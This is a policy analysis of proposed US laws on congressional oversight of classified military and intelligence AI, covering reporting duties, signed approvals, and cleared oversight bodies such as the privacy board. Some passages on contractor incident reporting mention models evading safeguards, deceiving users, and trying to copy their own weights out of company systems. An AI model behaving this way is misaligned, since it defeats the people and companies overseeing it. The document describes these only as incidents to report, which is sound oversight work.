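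Section 706 would create a more lasting record by giving the Director 60 days to set a policy for labeling AI output that contributes to intelligence for lethal targeting. The label must show that AI was involved, name the model and the task, and list someone who can answer questions. This would help address Faiza Patel's concern about unlabeled AI work in intelligence reports, since an investigator could trace the labels back after a mistaken strike. But the label only has to stay visible on the intelligence agencies' own systems, so the policy would not require it to accompany a finding that an officer copies into a military targeting program.

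### Incidents and AI agents

The same bill would require the intelligence agencies to start tracking AI incidents. Under section 703, their chief AI officer would have 180 days to set up a process for recording and evaluating compromises to the "confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of AI systems. These are standard computer security terms that cover theft, tampering and outages, but they would not obviously cover a model that keeps identifying the wrong person without having been attacked. The section does not require a report to Congress on the incidents, so the committees would have to ask for the records.

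Section 703 is stricter about AI agents, meaning systems that choose a series of actions toward a goal and can carry them out directly on other computers or data. The Director would have a year to review whether access controls are adequate for agents. The review would have to consider whether agencies can trace each action an agent takes to a cleared person it acted for. Until the review is complete, the Director could not let any outside department use the intelligence agencies' information in an agent.

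That ban gives other departments a reason to press for the review, which most reporting deadlines do not. It would also delay some useful work, perhaps for a year, and it does not stop the intelligence agencies from using agents themselves. After the review, the Director must issue guidance on agents. The Director must consider the sensible measures listed in the bill, such as logs of what agents do and ways to reverse unauthorized actions, but does not have to include them.

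Section 711 of the bill bans models that a court has found to have generated child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent, as well as models that fail a federal standard on such content. An agency head can keep a banned model by certifying adequate safeguards or by issuing a waiver on national security or research grounds. Either step requires notice to the intelligence committees within seven days, the shortest notice deadline in the bill. A waiver notice must include the justification, the cost and a plan for adding safeguards. Congress could apply the same arrangement to far more consequential decisions, such as putting a new model into a targeting system.

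Under other sections, the committees would learn about dangers but not about particular programs. The intelligence agencies' research arm would study how the agencies' use of AI could accidentally escalate a conflict, and simulate some of the scenarios. It would have to start the research within 90 days of enactment and brief the committees within 180 days. The National Security Agency (NSA) would report on whether the government's process for deciding when to disclose software flaws can handle flaws in AI systems.

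### The House intelligence bill

The House Intelligence Committee approved its own version in July 2026. It wrote and debated most of the bill behind closed doors, as it usually does, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). The bill would create a chief AI officer for the intelligence community and give the community's inspector general new authorities. It would also significantly increase funding for access to frontier models for intelligence collection and cyber operations, ExecutiveGov reported.

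These provisions could complement section 705. A chief AI officer would be well placed to assemble a report covering all the agencies, and a stronger inspector general could check it. But more spending on frontier models would also mean more uses to report. The two chambers must agree on a single text, so section 705 will become law only if the House accepts it.

### Every AI system with access to raw surveillance data

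Schiff's U.S. Senate bill, *S. 4402* (2026), covers less of the government but would require more detail. It applies to "unminimized" information collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the 1978 law on surveillance for foreign intelligence. Information is unminimized when agencies have not yet applied their rules for protecting what they collect about Americans. The attorney general and the Director of National Intelligence would have 120 days to report on every use of AI that has access to this information.

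For each use, the report must include:

- the system's name, function and purpose
- the agency or company that developed, trained or modified it
- the data used to train it, and whether the model and that data suit the task
- how the agency tested it, monitors it and has people review its work
- when it first got access, what it can see and which other data it draws on
- whether officials had already reported it, and any orders from the surveillance court about it

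The report would go to the intelligence and judiciary committees of both houses of Congress, and to the presiding judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court and the court that hears its appeals. Including the judges is important because the surveillance court reviews the agencies' procedures for handling the data and can order changes to them, while a congressional committee that objects to something in the report usually has to persuade the rest of Congress to act.

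S. 4402 is also the only one of these bills that clearly requires a public account of AI systems in use. The Justice Department and the Director's office would have to post an unclassified version of that account on their websites. How much it would reveal depends on what officials leave classified.

Before giving any other AI system access, the two officials would have to send the same recipients a notice and an assessment of whether the use is lawful. The bill sets no minimum notice period, so they could send the notice an hour beforehand. It does not require anyone's approval, and it makes no exception for emergencies, though the agencies would surely want one. It is unclear whether a new version of an approved model counts as a new system. If it does not, an agency could replace most of what made the original trustworthy without sending another notice.

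Access to data is still a better trigger for reporting than novelty, because an auditor can compare the report with the government's own records of which systems can open a database. It is much harder to check whether officials were "considering" a use last spring. The main drawback of this clarity is that the bill covers only FISA material. It would not cover data that agencies buy from brokers, or most of what they collect abroad under other authority, so the reports would answer only part of Warren's question about AI and bulk data on Americans.

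### What AI companies would have to tell the Pentagon

The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026, from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, would require reports from companies. It would cover those with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, according to Vincent. The secretary of defense would have 180 days to write the regulations.

A covered company would have to tell the Pentagon about its security practices and who has access to its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It would also have to report past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without a prompt. From then on, it would have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours, and a serious vulnerability or worrying model behavior within seven days. The certifications every 90 days are meant to keep the rest of the information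 up to date.

Banks presents the bill mainly as protection against spies and thieves. Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, emphasizes that the Pentagon is deploying powerful AI without sensible guardrails. The same reports can serve both purposes, which probably explains why the two senators could agree on them.

Outsiders could not easily tell which companies would be covered. In 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts with four AI companies worth up to $200 million each, but actual spending may be lower. The Pentagon has given no comparable details of the May 2026 agreements. A fixed dollar threshold would also leave out a small supplier whose model does very sensitive work.

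In June, Gillibrand alone had introduced a related bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 4656. It has the same 72-hour and seven-day deadlines but does not include the 90-day certifications. It has no dollar threshold, so it covers any company that supplies the Pentagon with a frontier model, and it lets the secretary decide which models qualify. It also restricts how the military may use AI, while the October bill seems to concentrate on the companies' security.

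The two bills may also differ in what Congress would learn. As Vincent describes the Banks–Gillibrand bill, companies would report to the Pentagon, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon would have to pass any of those reports on to Congress. S. 4656 would require the secretary to notify the House and Senate armed services committees within seven days of receiving a company's first report, or of the Pentagon discovering an incident itself. The committees should therefore hear of a theft within ten days of the company discovering it, and of dangerous model behavior within about two weeks. The requirement does not extend to the intelligence or appropriations committees.

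The incidents reportable under S. 4656 include not only conventional hacking but also a model's own attempts to copy its weights out of a company's systems, tampering with training data, deceptive behavior, and new abilities in cyberattack or biological weapons. Worrying behavior counts only if nobody had previously disclosed it to the Pentagon. If a company has already warned that its model sometimes deceives users, it might not have to report a serious case of deception on a military network. The provision on notice to Congress mistakenly refers to company reports under a subsection that is about guidance, a drafting error the sponsor could easily correct.

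A larger limit of both bills is that a company can report only what it can see, which in Anthropic's case was very little. The reports would give the Pentagon a good deal of information about dangers that start in a company's laboratory, but they would reveal much less about misuse by the Pentagon. S. 4656 does not list such misuse as an incident.

The House has considered a much weaker version. Ronny Jackson, a Texas Republican, offered *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), published by the House Rules Committee, as an addition to the FY2027 NDAA. It would have the Pentagon issue guidance to AI contractors on spies and other insider threats, but it states that no company has to follow the guidance. The defense committees would get a report by July 1, 2028, which would give them an overview of the risk but would not notify them of particular thefts.

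### Notice before high-consequence uses

S. 4656 would also require the military to report its own uses of AI to Congress. The secretary would have to designate certain uses as high-consequence, including support for lethal targeting, cyber operations with effects outside the Pentagon's networks, autonomous weapons and the analysis of people inside the United States. The secretary would have to notify the armed services committees 15 days before the first operational deployment of a category of such uses. In extraordinary circumstances the secretary could wait until 48 hours after deployment, but would have to explain why.

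The notice must cover the mission, the testing, the safeguards and the people accountable for the system. For the defense committees, this would be a big improvement on the current duties because it would include software that recommends a target for someone else to strike.

The word "category" could create a loophole. The Pentagon could point to Maven and argue that it deployed AI support for targeting long ago, so it could give the same work to a much more capable model next year without any notice. The bill would be stronger if it required a separate notice for each new system and each major change to an existing one.

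S. 4656 would ban autonomous weapons other than certain defensive and nonlethal systems. The Pentagon could field any other kind only after Congress passed a joint resolution. For the exempted systems, the secretary would have to certify in writing that a system had passed legal review and realistic testing, and send the certification to the defense committees at least 30 days before fielding it.

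This last duty is far too broad if read literally. The list of exceptions includes semi-autonomous weapons, which strike only targets that an operator has selected. The bill defines these broadly enough to include ordinary homing missiles, so the committees could receive many certifications for familiar munitions and miss the one for a new kind of drone.

### After-action reports on military AI

Six days later, Schiff introduced a bill with a different approach, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), also called the HALO Act or S. 4697. Most of the bill sets design, testing and approval rules for weapons that use AI to choose or recommend targets. Its reporting rules apply more broadly and would require information to be sent to the intelligence, armed services and judiciary committees of both chambers.

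Every six months, the secretary would have to provide after-action reports on significant operational uses of AI over the preceding year. The reports would have to assess how well the system and its human supervisors performed, and describe critical incidents in detail, including any that killed or injured civilians. The bill's definition covers AI that the Pentagon uses for any purpose, so this duty should apply to Maven as well as weapons. Systems that only identify potential targets are exempt from several of the bill's design rules, but not from its reporting rules.

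This report would be the best source in any of the bills on what happened after the Pentagon deployed a system. Advance notices contain predictions, and tests cannot reproduce everything that occurs in a war. But the Pentagon would decide which uses were "significant," and the report would also have to describe "exemplary" uses of AI, which invites officials to fill it with their successes.

A second report every six months would list each fielded system whose compliance the secretary cannot certify, with a reason for keeping it and a plan to fix or retire it. Within about a year of enactment, the Pentagon would also have to review the weapons it already uses and attest in writing whether each one complies. The bill orders the secretary to "immediately cease all use" of any system that fails, yet it also calls for a justification for continuing to use the system until it is fixed. Congress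 would have to clarify which it meant, because the Pentagon would presumably choose the reading that let it keep the weapon.

### The two versions of the defense bill

The annual defense bill is the most likely way for any of these proposals to become law. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version by 18 votes to 9 on June 10, 2026 (Breaking Defense, 2026). That version would also create a combatant command for autonomous systems.

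*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate committee's framework for autonomous weapons and military AI that stresses human judgment and ultimate human responsibility. The framework largely follows language from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, two senior Democrats on military matters. The committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these systems, whereas S. 4656 would ban most of them until Congress approved each one.

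Such rules would be harder to undo than Directive 3000.09. But without a duty to report, they would do less for congressional oversight, because a committee cannot easily tell whether commanders are using good judgment inside a secret program. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the House and Senate drafts between them also cover AI procurement and adversaries' AI capabilities.

### Deadlines, recipients and penalties compared

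The table lists the main reporting duties for which a bill's text or a detailed account is public. "Public version" means a version the government would have to publish.

| Proposal | Trigger | Timing | Recipient | Form | Public version | Penalty for failure | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 4615, section 705 | An agency considers a novel use | 90 days after enactment, then every 180 days | Intelligence committees | Classified report | No | None | On the Senate calendar; committee report filed August 5, 2026 |
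| S. 4615, section 702 | Review of AI in targeting | Once, 180 days after enactment | Intelligence committees | Unclassified report, with optional classified annex | No | None | As above |
| S. 4402, report | AI has access to raw FISA data | Once, 120 days after enactment | Intelligence and judiciary committees; two presiding judges | Unclassified and classified versions | Yes | None | Referred to Senate Judiciary, April 27, 2026 |
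| S. 4402, notice | Another AI system is to get access | Before access | Same as for the report | Notice and legal assessment | No | None | As above |
| Banks–Gillibrand bill | Incident, vulnerability or regular certification | 72 hours, 7 days or every 90 days | Pentagon; Congress unclear | Company report or certification | Unclear | Unclear | Proposed in the Senate by October 8, 2026 |
| S. 4656, incidents | A company reports an incident or the Pentagon finds one | Within 7 days | Armed services committees | Notice | No | None | Referred to Senate Armed Services, June 2, 2026 |
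| S. 4656, deployments | First deployment of a high-consequence category | 15 days before, or 48 hours after in extraordinary circumstances | Armed services committees | Notice | No | None | As above |
| S. 4656, weapons | Fielding of an excepted weapon | 30 days before | Defense committees | Written certification | No | No lawful fielding without certification | As above |
| S. 4697, reports | Regular dates | Every 6 months | Intelligence, armed services and judiciary committees | Reports | No | None | Referred to Senate Armed Services, June 8, 2026 |
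| S. 4697, existing weapons | Review of systems in use | Within about a year of enactment | Same as for the reports | Written attestation | No | Pentagon must stop using systems that fail | As above |

The proposals are weakest on penalties. None of the reporting duties in S. 4615's AI title, S. 4402, S. 4656 or S. 4697 comes with a fine or a funding bar, which would stop an agency from spending money on an activity until it had reported that activity. If the Director of National Intelligence failed to send a section 705 report, the bills would give the committees no new way to compel it.

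Under S. 4656, the Pentagon could not lawfully field an excepted weapon without the secretary's certification, so the officials who want the weapon would also want the paperwork finished. This seems better than a deadline alone. Congress could fairly easily extend the approach to other uses, for example by making the notice in S. 4402 a legal condition of access to the data, with a short grace period for emergencies.

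Even if Congress passed every bill in the table, the committees would still lack some basic information. None of the four numbered bills would require the Pentagon to send the committees its contracts with AI companies. Nor would any of them create a full list of the models running on the military's classified networks, although the reports required by S. 4697 would reveal some of those models.

### The chances of enactment

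S. 4615 has the best prospects of the intelligence proposals. The Senate Intelligence Committee passed it 14 to 3, according to *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), from Senator Warner's office. LegiScan's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) shows no action since the committee filed its written report on August 5, but the bill could still pass as part of the NDAA. S. 4615 would also repeal requirements for some older reports and briefings that the committee considers unnecessary, outdated or duplicative, which may make agencies more willing to accept new ones.

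The full House had passed its NDAA by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared it with the Senate committee's version. The legislation was still pending on November 2, when industry groups were trying to attach a cybersecurity law to it (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

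The bills from Schiff and Gillibrand will probably need to go into the same package, because few standalone bills on military AI are likely to get floor time. Contractor reporting may be the easiest to pass. It has a Republican sponsor, and Fox says Banks worked on such a requirement in the NDAA. The Pentagon may also resist it less than a duty to tell Congress about targeting or surveillance, because it places more of the burden on companies.

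## Should the president or a cabinet officer have to sign for each high-risk use?

Ashley Deeks proposed in *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (2023) that the president personally approve the riskiest uses of AI by the military and intelligence agencies and then notify Congress. She borrowed the procedure from the law on covert action, which took its present form in 1991. A signature suits the decision to start using an AI tool but cannot cover everything the tool then does. It also does little for oversight if the signer can keep it from Congress.

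### How a covert action finding works

A covert action is an attempt by the US government to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding its role. Secretly paying a foreign newspaper to run friendly articles is one example. Ordinary spying doesn't count, because its main purpose is to gather information.

The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires the president to sign a written finding before an agency starts a covert action. In it, the president determines that the action is "necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives" and important to national security. The finding must name each agency that will fund the action or take a significant part in it, and state whether outsiders such as a foreign government may be involved. It cannot authorize anything that would violate the Constitution or a federal statute.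 In an emergency, the president may decide first and put the finding in writing within 48 hours. Otherwise, a finding cannot approve an action that has already happened.

The president must then report the finding in writing to the intelligence committees, as soon as possible and before the action begins. When limiting access to the eight congressional leaders, the president must give them written reasons and give the other committee members at least a general description. After 180 days, the president must either open the finding to all committee members or justify the restriction again. A president who gives no advance notice must inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay.

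Agencies must also tell the committees about significant failures, and the president must notify them in writing of any significant change to the action or major new undertaking under an existing finding. The factors that make an undertaking significant include a serious risk to life, a large cost and likely damage to diplomatic relations if it became public.

The law also forbids covert actions intended to influence US politics, public opinion, policies or media. A companion section forbids agencies to spend money on a covert action until the president has issued a finding, which gives subordinates a good reason to insist on one. However, the spending rule requires only the finding, not notice to Congress, so it is weaker than a true funding bar.

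### The "AI Determination"

Deeks would apply most of this procedure to high-risk AI that existing reporting laws do not cover. Her list includes tools that could start an armed conflict, launch nuclear weapons or use physical force without a human decision. It also includes tools that lead directly to decisions to detain or prosecute people, and tools that might cause dangerous international tension if an adversary discovered them.

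The president could not authorize such a tool without signing an "AI Determination" that:

- briefly describes the tool
- determines that its use is necessary to promote US national security
- identifies the agencies that may use it
- assesses that its use would not violate the Constitution or US law
- concludes that the benefits outweigh the risks

The president would have to notify certain committees within a short time of signing, and keep them informed of significant failures and changes in how agencies use the tool. Unlike the covert action statute, this outline does not clearly require notice before the use begins. Its ban on political influence would be wider than the statute's, because it would cover uses that are highly likely to sway Americans even if nobody intends them to. For example, a deepfake video that an agency makes for a foreign audience might spread in the United States.

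If a presidential signature proved too slow or burdensome, Deeks would let cabinet-level officials sign for their own agencies and send the determinations to the committees that oversee those agencies.

Deeks refined the idea in a July 2025 interview with Lawfare, where she defined high-risk AI mainly as tools that can kill people or lead to their detention, and said the president would act on recommendations from several agencies and their lawyers. Her 2025 book proposes banning AI in nuclear command and control, according to Patel's review. Deeks wrote in Just Security that she would settle for a reporting duty if Congress cannot agree on a full statute. She would also have the executive branch set up its own review of high-risk tools, whatever Congress does. In March 2026 she still recommended presidential sign-off, but expected Congress to take only small steps unless a major crisis forced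 larger ones (Handrinos (2026), in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*).

### A tool that recommends people for detention

Suppose the Army wants to use an AI tool in a foreign conflict. The tool combines phone records, travel data and informants' reports, and recommends people for soldiers to detain.

The first problem is whether the tool needs a determination at all. Deeks's 2023 list includes detention, but she describes the list as tools that risk loss of life or serious damage to foreign relations, and a detention tool might risk neither. Her 2025 definition is clearer, but the Army's lawyers could still argue that the tool does not lead "directly" to detention if a soldier reviews each name.

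If the tool qualifies, the description and the list of agencies are easy to write. To show necessity, the Army would have to explain why its analysts cannot do the job without the tool. The legal assessment is harder. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from Deeks's book, explains that government lawyers may struggle to trace the data a contractor used to train a system, so they may not know whether the data was obtained unlawfully. They may also have to decide whether a law that assumes a human will make a judgment allows an algorithm to make it instead.

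The weighing of benefits and risks should depend on error rates, which can be high even for a tool that looks accurate. For example, a tool might screen 100,000 people, of whom 200 are fighters. If it flags 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, soldiers will receive 180 correct names and 998 wrong ones, so about 85% of the people on the list would not be fighters.

Deeks's outline does not require the determination to include such a figure, so a president could sign without seeing one. Congress could borrow a test from a bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat. The bill would let the secretary of defense waive a ban on certain autonomous weapons only if their error rate were no higher than that of trained human operators, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026).

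If commanders began using the same list to choose people for airstrikes after the Army deployed the tool, the committees should hear about it, because that would be a significant change in use. It is less clear whether a "significant failure" would take one wrongful detention or hundreds.

Kirsten Gillibrand's U.S. Senate bill, S. 4656, would let officials below cabinet rank sign. An official at least as senior as an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to determine in writing that each high-consequence use had met eight requirements, including realistic testing, legal review, logs that investigators can use, and procedures for operators to override the system. The bill forbids AI to replace human judgment in detention decisions, but detention would need a signature only if the secretary added it to the bill's list of high-consequence uses.

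### The 48-hour rule for cyber operations

Congress chose a lighter procedure for military cyber operations. Under 10 U.S.C. 395, the secretary of defense must notify the defense committees in writing within 48 hours after a sensitive operation. The statute does not require a signed approval or advance notice.

The rule covers operations intended to have a cyber effect on a foreign terrorist group or a country that the United States is not openly fighting. The operation must also carry a "medium or high" risk of, for example, collateral effects, political retaliation or unwanted detection. The secretary can add other operations. Training exercises with the consent of the countries affected are exempt, and so are covert actions, which have their own rules.

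| Procedure | Who approves | When Congress hears | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert action finding | President | Normally before the action | A hidden US effort to influence conditions abroad |
| Deeks's AI Determination | President, or a cabinet-level official | Shortly after signing | A high-risk AI tool |
| Cyber notice | No approval required by this section | Within 48 hours after the operation | A cyber operation with medium or high risk |
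| S. 4656 | Under secretary, vice chairman or above | 15 days before first deployment of a category, or 48 hours after in extraordinary circumstances | A high-consequence military use |

The best feature of the cyber rule is that it relies partly on assessments planners already make. An AI rule could similarly depend on a tool's measured error rate and the number of people it screens. The weakness is that an officer who would rather not notify Congress can grade a risk as low.

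The cyber rule also has gaps. Ali (2019), in *The Bloody Nose*, argued that it would not affect the oversight of some cyber operations that prepare for a conventional attack. Quarterly briefings on military cyber activities, including clandestine ones, may cover some of what the notices miss. Congress has amended the definition of a sensitive operation twice since 2018, so it would not have to get an AI definition right the first time.

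A 48-hour deadline can usually start when a cyber operation ends, but an AI tool may run for years. For AI, the 48 hours would have to start with the first operational use or with a serious error.

### Software that changes every week

A supplier may update its model every week, and a president who had to sign each time would soon sign without reading. The covert action statute deals with a similar problem by requiring notice, after the original approval, only of significant changes. For AI, Congress could define a change as significant if it introduces a new underlying model or source of data, or reduces human review. A routine patch would need no notice as long as tests showed that the tool still performed as well as before.

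Deeks would require updates when a tool's use changes. The law should also require them when the model changes, because a new model may behave quite differently even if the use stays the same.

Patel's objection about systems that run around the clock can be only partly answered. Someone can sign for the decision to switch on a system, but not for each of its later outputs. If Congress listed the errors that agencies must report, wrongful deaths would be an obvious first item.

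### Which tools would need a signature

The history of covert action suggests that agencies will look for uses of AI that fall just outside any definition of high-risk use. The covert action statute exempts "traditional military activities" but does not define them. Pentagon doctrine counts "operational preparation of the environment" as one, which can include scouting a target or building infrastructure where troops may later fight. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) reports that Congress has worried that the military overuses this label and so avoids the intelligence committees.

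The Pentagon could do something similar by calling a targeting tool "decision support." Under Deeks's 2023 list, software such as Maven might not need a signature, because it does not use force on its own. The list in S. 4656 avoids this problem by including support for lethal targeting. It seems the better approach, although it would cover many more systems.

The intelligence agencies already have an internal directive that treats some new collection techniques as significant enough to report to Congress. An AI tool that changed how an agency intercepts calls might qualify, but each agency decides for itself what is reportable. A statutory list of what must be reported would give agencies less discretion.

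For the most dangerous uses, Congress could avoid relying on an official's signature. The Senate's defense bill includes Slotkin's ban on lethal autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment but drops the secretary's power to waive it, Just Security notes. In Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*, John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict says that where AI could kill civilians with little human input, he would rather have Congress vote to allow a system than let officials waive the rules.

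### How many signatures, and whose?

Nobody could sign for each AI-assisted strike in a large war. The United States reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign against Iran, about one every 86 seconds. Deeks's proposal would instead require a signature for each high-risk tool. If a tenth of the Pentagon's 378 reported AI uses were high-risk, which is only a guess, officials would need to prepare about 38 determinations, few enough for a cabinet secretary to read in a year.

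Letting lower-ranking officials sign would save time but could make the signature less valuable. Roberto González, an anthropologist at San José State University who studies military technology, asked Responsible Statecraft what the law would achieve if an under secretary such as Emil Michael, who strongly supports military AI, could sign. A cabinet secretary seems a better choice for most high-risk tools, with the president signing for any that could start a war.

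A senior signer may still not understand the tool. The staff of the National Security Commission on AI, a body Congress created, interviewed many officials who admitted they did not understand basic AI concepts. These officials may also be under pressure to approve tools quickly to stay ahead of China.

Alan Rozenshtein, who interviewed Deeks for Lawfare, suggested that a presidential signature would make the secrecy less of a problem but leave the model as opaque as before. Deeks largely agreed, but said that if committees regularly asked why a system had picked one target over another, agencies would have an incentive to use systems that could give some explanation. Congress could also cut off funds until a system became accurate enough. Deeks also warns that a model's explanation may be made up, so measured error rates would probably be more useful than such explanations to both the signer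 and the committees.

### When the signer wants the program hidden

Requiring a signature does not by itself ensure that anyone outside the executive branch learns of the use. In January 1986, President Reagan signed a finding for secret missile transfers to Iran but did not inform the intelligence committees (Congressional Research Service, 2006). Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association regards the exceptions in the Gillibrand and Slotkin bills as strict, but he conceded to Responsible Statecraft that a determined Pentagon will always find a way around Congress.

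The signature would still make it hard for a president or secretary to blame subordinates later. It would probably also bring more people into the decision. Several administrations have had lawyers from different agencies review draft covert action findings, and Deeks expects a similar group to review AI determinations. A lawyer in that group could object to an unlawful program or alert an inspector general. However, a president determined to hide such a program could keep the group small and choose its members.

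Deeks's 2023 outline does not include the spending rule that enforces the requirement for covert action findings. Congress should add a similar rule that makes it unlawful for an official to pay for a high-risk tool until the president or secretary has signed. To prevent a signer from hiding the determination from Congress, the rule would also have to require proof that the committees had received it, with a short grace period for emergencies.

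## Could a cleared board, auditor or inspector examine these programs from inside?

In reports and signed determinations, an agency describes its own program. A cleared overseer could check that description against the software, its logs and the accounts of people who use it. Such an overseer is a person or body outside the program's chain of command, with clearances and a legal right to examine the program. No existing body has enough access to do this for classified AI as a whole. Congress has three main designs to choose from: a board for national security AI, audits by GAO, and resident inspectors who work full time where the programs run. Resident inspectors have the best record, although it comes from nuclear weapons plants, not software.

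A cleared board, auditor or inspector would need four things. It needs access to models, data, logs and staff without first showing that something has gone wrong. It needs people who can test an AI system, because an auditor who can only read the agency's own test report is not much better placed than a congressional committee. Its leaders need some protection against dismissal for an unwelcome finding. It also needs a right to publish its findings, at least with classified details removed, because an agency can easily ignore criticism that nobody else hears.

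Laperruque (2024), in *Testimony of Jake Laperruque*, told a House committee that independent experts should test AI before an agency buys it and regularly afterward, in real conditions and with the agency's own settings. He said that many police forces, and the FBI, set up facial recognition to return a list of possible matches for every photo, however weak the matches are. An auditor who read only the supplier's accuracy figures would miss the effect of such settings.

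### An authority for national security AI

In her 2023 statement to senators, Patel asked Congress to create an independent body to oversee AI's effects on privacy and civil liberties. Congress could expand the mandate of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a small federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programs, or set up a new body. Patel and Patrick Toomey, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, later worked out the design in *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, published by Just Security.

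The proposed oversight authority would cover all AI in national security systems, which the civilian rules leave out. The existing board's remit, which covers only action against terrorism, is too narrow. The board could miss AI that the government used to monitor racial justice protesters or in counterintelligence programs aimed at Chinese Americans. The new authority would oversee each system from the first decision to deploy it through later audits and changes, and would consider discrimination as well as privacy. It could recommend that an agency stop using a system if the risks to people's rights outweighed the need for it.

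Patel and Toomey would give the authority these powers and resources:

- access to agencies' staff and documents, including classified ones, and to the models, their underlying data and the way agencies trained and tested them
- notice of every existing or proposed national security AI system, from a senior official in each agency
- subpoenas for companies and other outsiders, issued through the attorney general
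- full-time members, some with expertise in machine learning, plus salaries that can attract technical staff and a committee of outside experts
- a duty to seek declassification of its reports, and to challenge agencies that classify too much

The notice requirement may be the most valuable item. No enacted law requires a list of classified AI systems, and the notices would in effect create one, which the authority could use to decide what to examine. Even without creating a new body, Congress could adopt this requirement by having the agencies send the notices to GAO or the committees.

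The case for an authority outside the agencies rests on the record of internal reviewers. The Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office, for example, has used AI tools to analyze what Americans write on social media. The department's privacy, civil rights and legal staff review documents about such tools. According to Patel, operational officials have easily overruled these staff, who are not equipped to evaluate an AI system rigorously.

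The proposed authority could only make recommendations, which an agency could ignore. The attorney general, who serves the president, could refuse to issue a subpoena to a contractor whose records would embarrass the administration. It is also unclear whether the authority could examine AI in covert actions, which the existing board cannot review. Just Security recommends six-year terms for members, the same as the existing board's, but the proposal's largest omission is that it includes nothing to stop a president from ending those terms early.

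### What the privacy board achieved

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board began inside the White House in 2004, and Congress made it an independent agency in 2007. Its most important work was a 2014 report on the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. Board members had seen the classified evidence and found no case in which the program had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. A majority also concluded that the program had no sound legal basis. Congress ended the bulk collection the following year. The board was not solely responsible for that, because Edward Snowden's leaks had already made the program notorious, but it settled a factual dispute that outsiders could not have.

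This is close to what Congress would want from an AI authority. When an agency claims that a secret model finds terrorists, it holds the relevant evidence, and a small group of cleared outsiders can check whether that evidence supports the claim. Agencies also seem to have cooperated, since the board's reports contain no complaints about access.

The board's record on publication is weaker. The law requires it to make its reports public as far as classification allows, but it did not seek to declassify its report on XKeyscore, an NSA tool for searching intercepted internet traffic. One of the board's own members criticized this failure, and Patel and Toomey want a duty to ask for declassification because of it.

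The board was also small. At the end of 2023 it had 25 staff, only one of whom it identified as a technologist, and a budget of $12.3 million. That was less than 0.01% of what the government spent on counterterrorism in 2018, by the estimate in Just Security. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security had $214.9 million. Every board member except the chair worked part time, with a limit on paid days per year, which probably contributed to high turnover. By the time Patel and Toomey wrote, the board had issued eight public reports on counterterrorism programs and four follow-up assessments. An authority working at this pace could examine only a handful of the Pentagon's hundreds of AI uses.

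### How the board lost its quorum

The board needs three of its five members to act, and it has often lacked them. After Congress made it independent, years passed before it had enough members to function. During that period, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) wrote that for practical purposes there was no board. The board lost its quorum again in 2017. The Intercept (2017) reported that members first hurried to finish several classified reports, including a detailed study of the CIA.

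Those gaps arose because presidents and the Senate were slow to fill empty seats. In January 2025, President Trump deliberately created another by removing the board's three Democrats, Sharon Bradford Franklin, Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc. One seat was already vacant, so only Beth Williams, a Republican, remained. WLS-AM reported that Franklin's term was to end that week, Felten's in January 2026 and LeBlanc's in January 2029. Felten is a computer scientist, so the board also lost the member best able to assess an AI system.

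Felten and LeBlanc sued, and that May Judge Reggie Walton declared the removals void, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). The appeals court suspended Walton's ruling while it considered the case (D.C. Circuit (2025)). That October, it put the case on hold until the Supreme Court had decided a similar dispute about the Federal Trade Commission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). The Supreme Court has since ruled that presidents may fire members of independent agencies, as Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits* reports.

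The privacy board's case was still undecided on November 13, 2026, when James (2026) urged the appeals court to protect the board in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*. Four days later, a panel of that court considered removals at two government boards that Birle (2026) calls obscure in *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*. The privacy board was probably one of them.

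The board remains open, but LeBlanc told Hendrix in an interview that it cannot conduct board-level business without a quorum. Its staff can still work, and in October 2024, while the board had a quorum, it adopted rules that let staff issue reports without one. In 2026 the board used these rules to publish a report on Section 702, the law that lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from US companies without individual warrants. PCLOB's *Events and Press* also records talks with a European commissioner about the board's role in protecting data that companies transfer from Europe.

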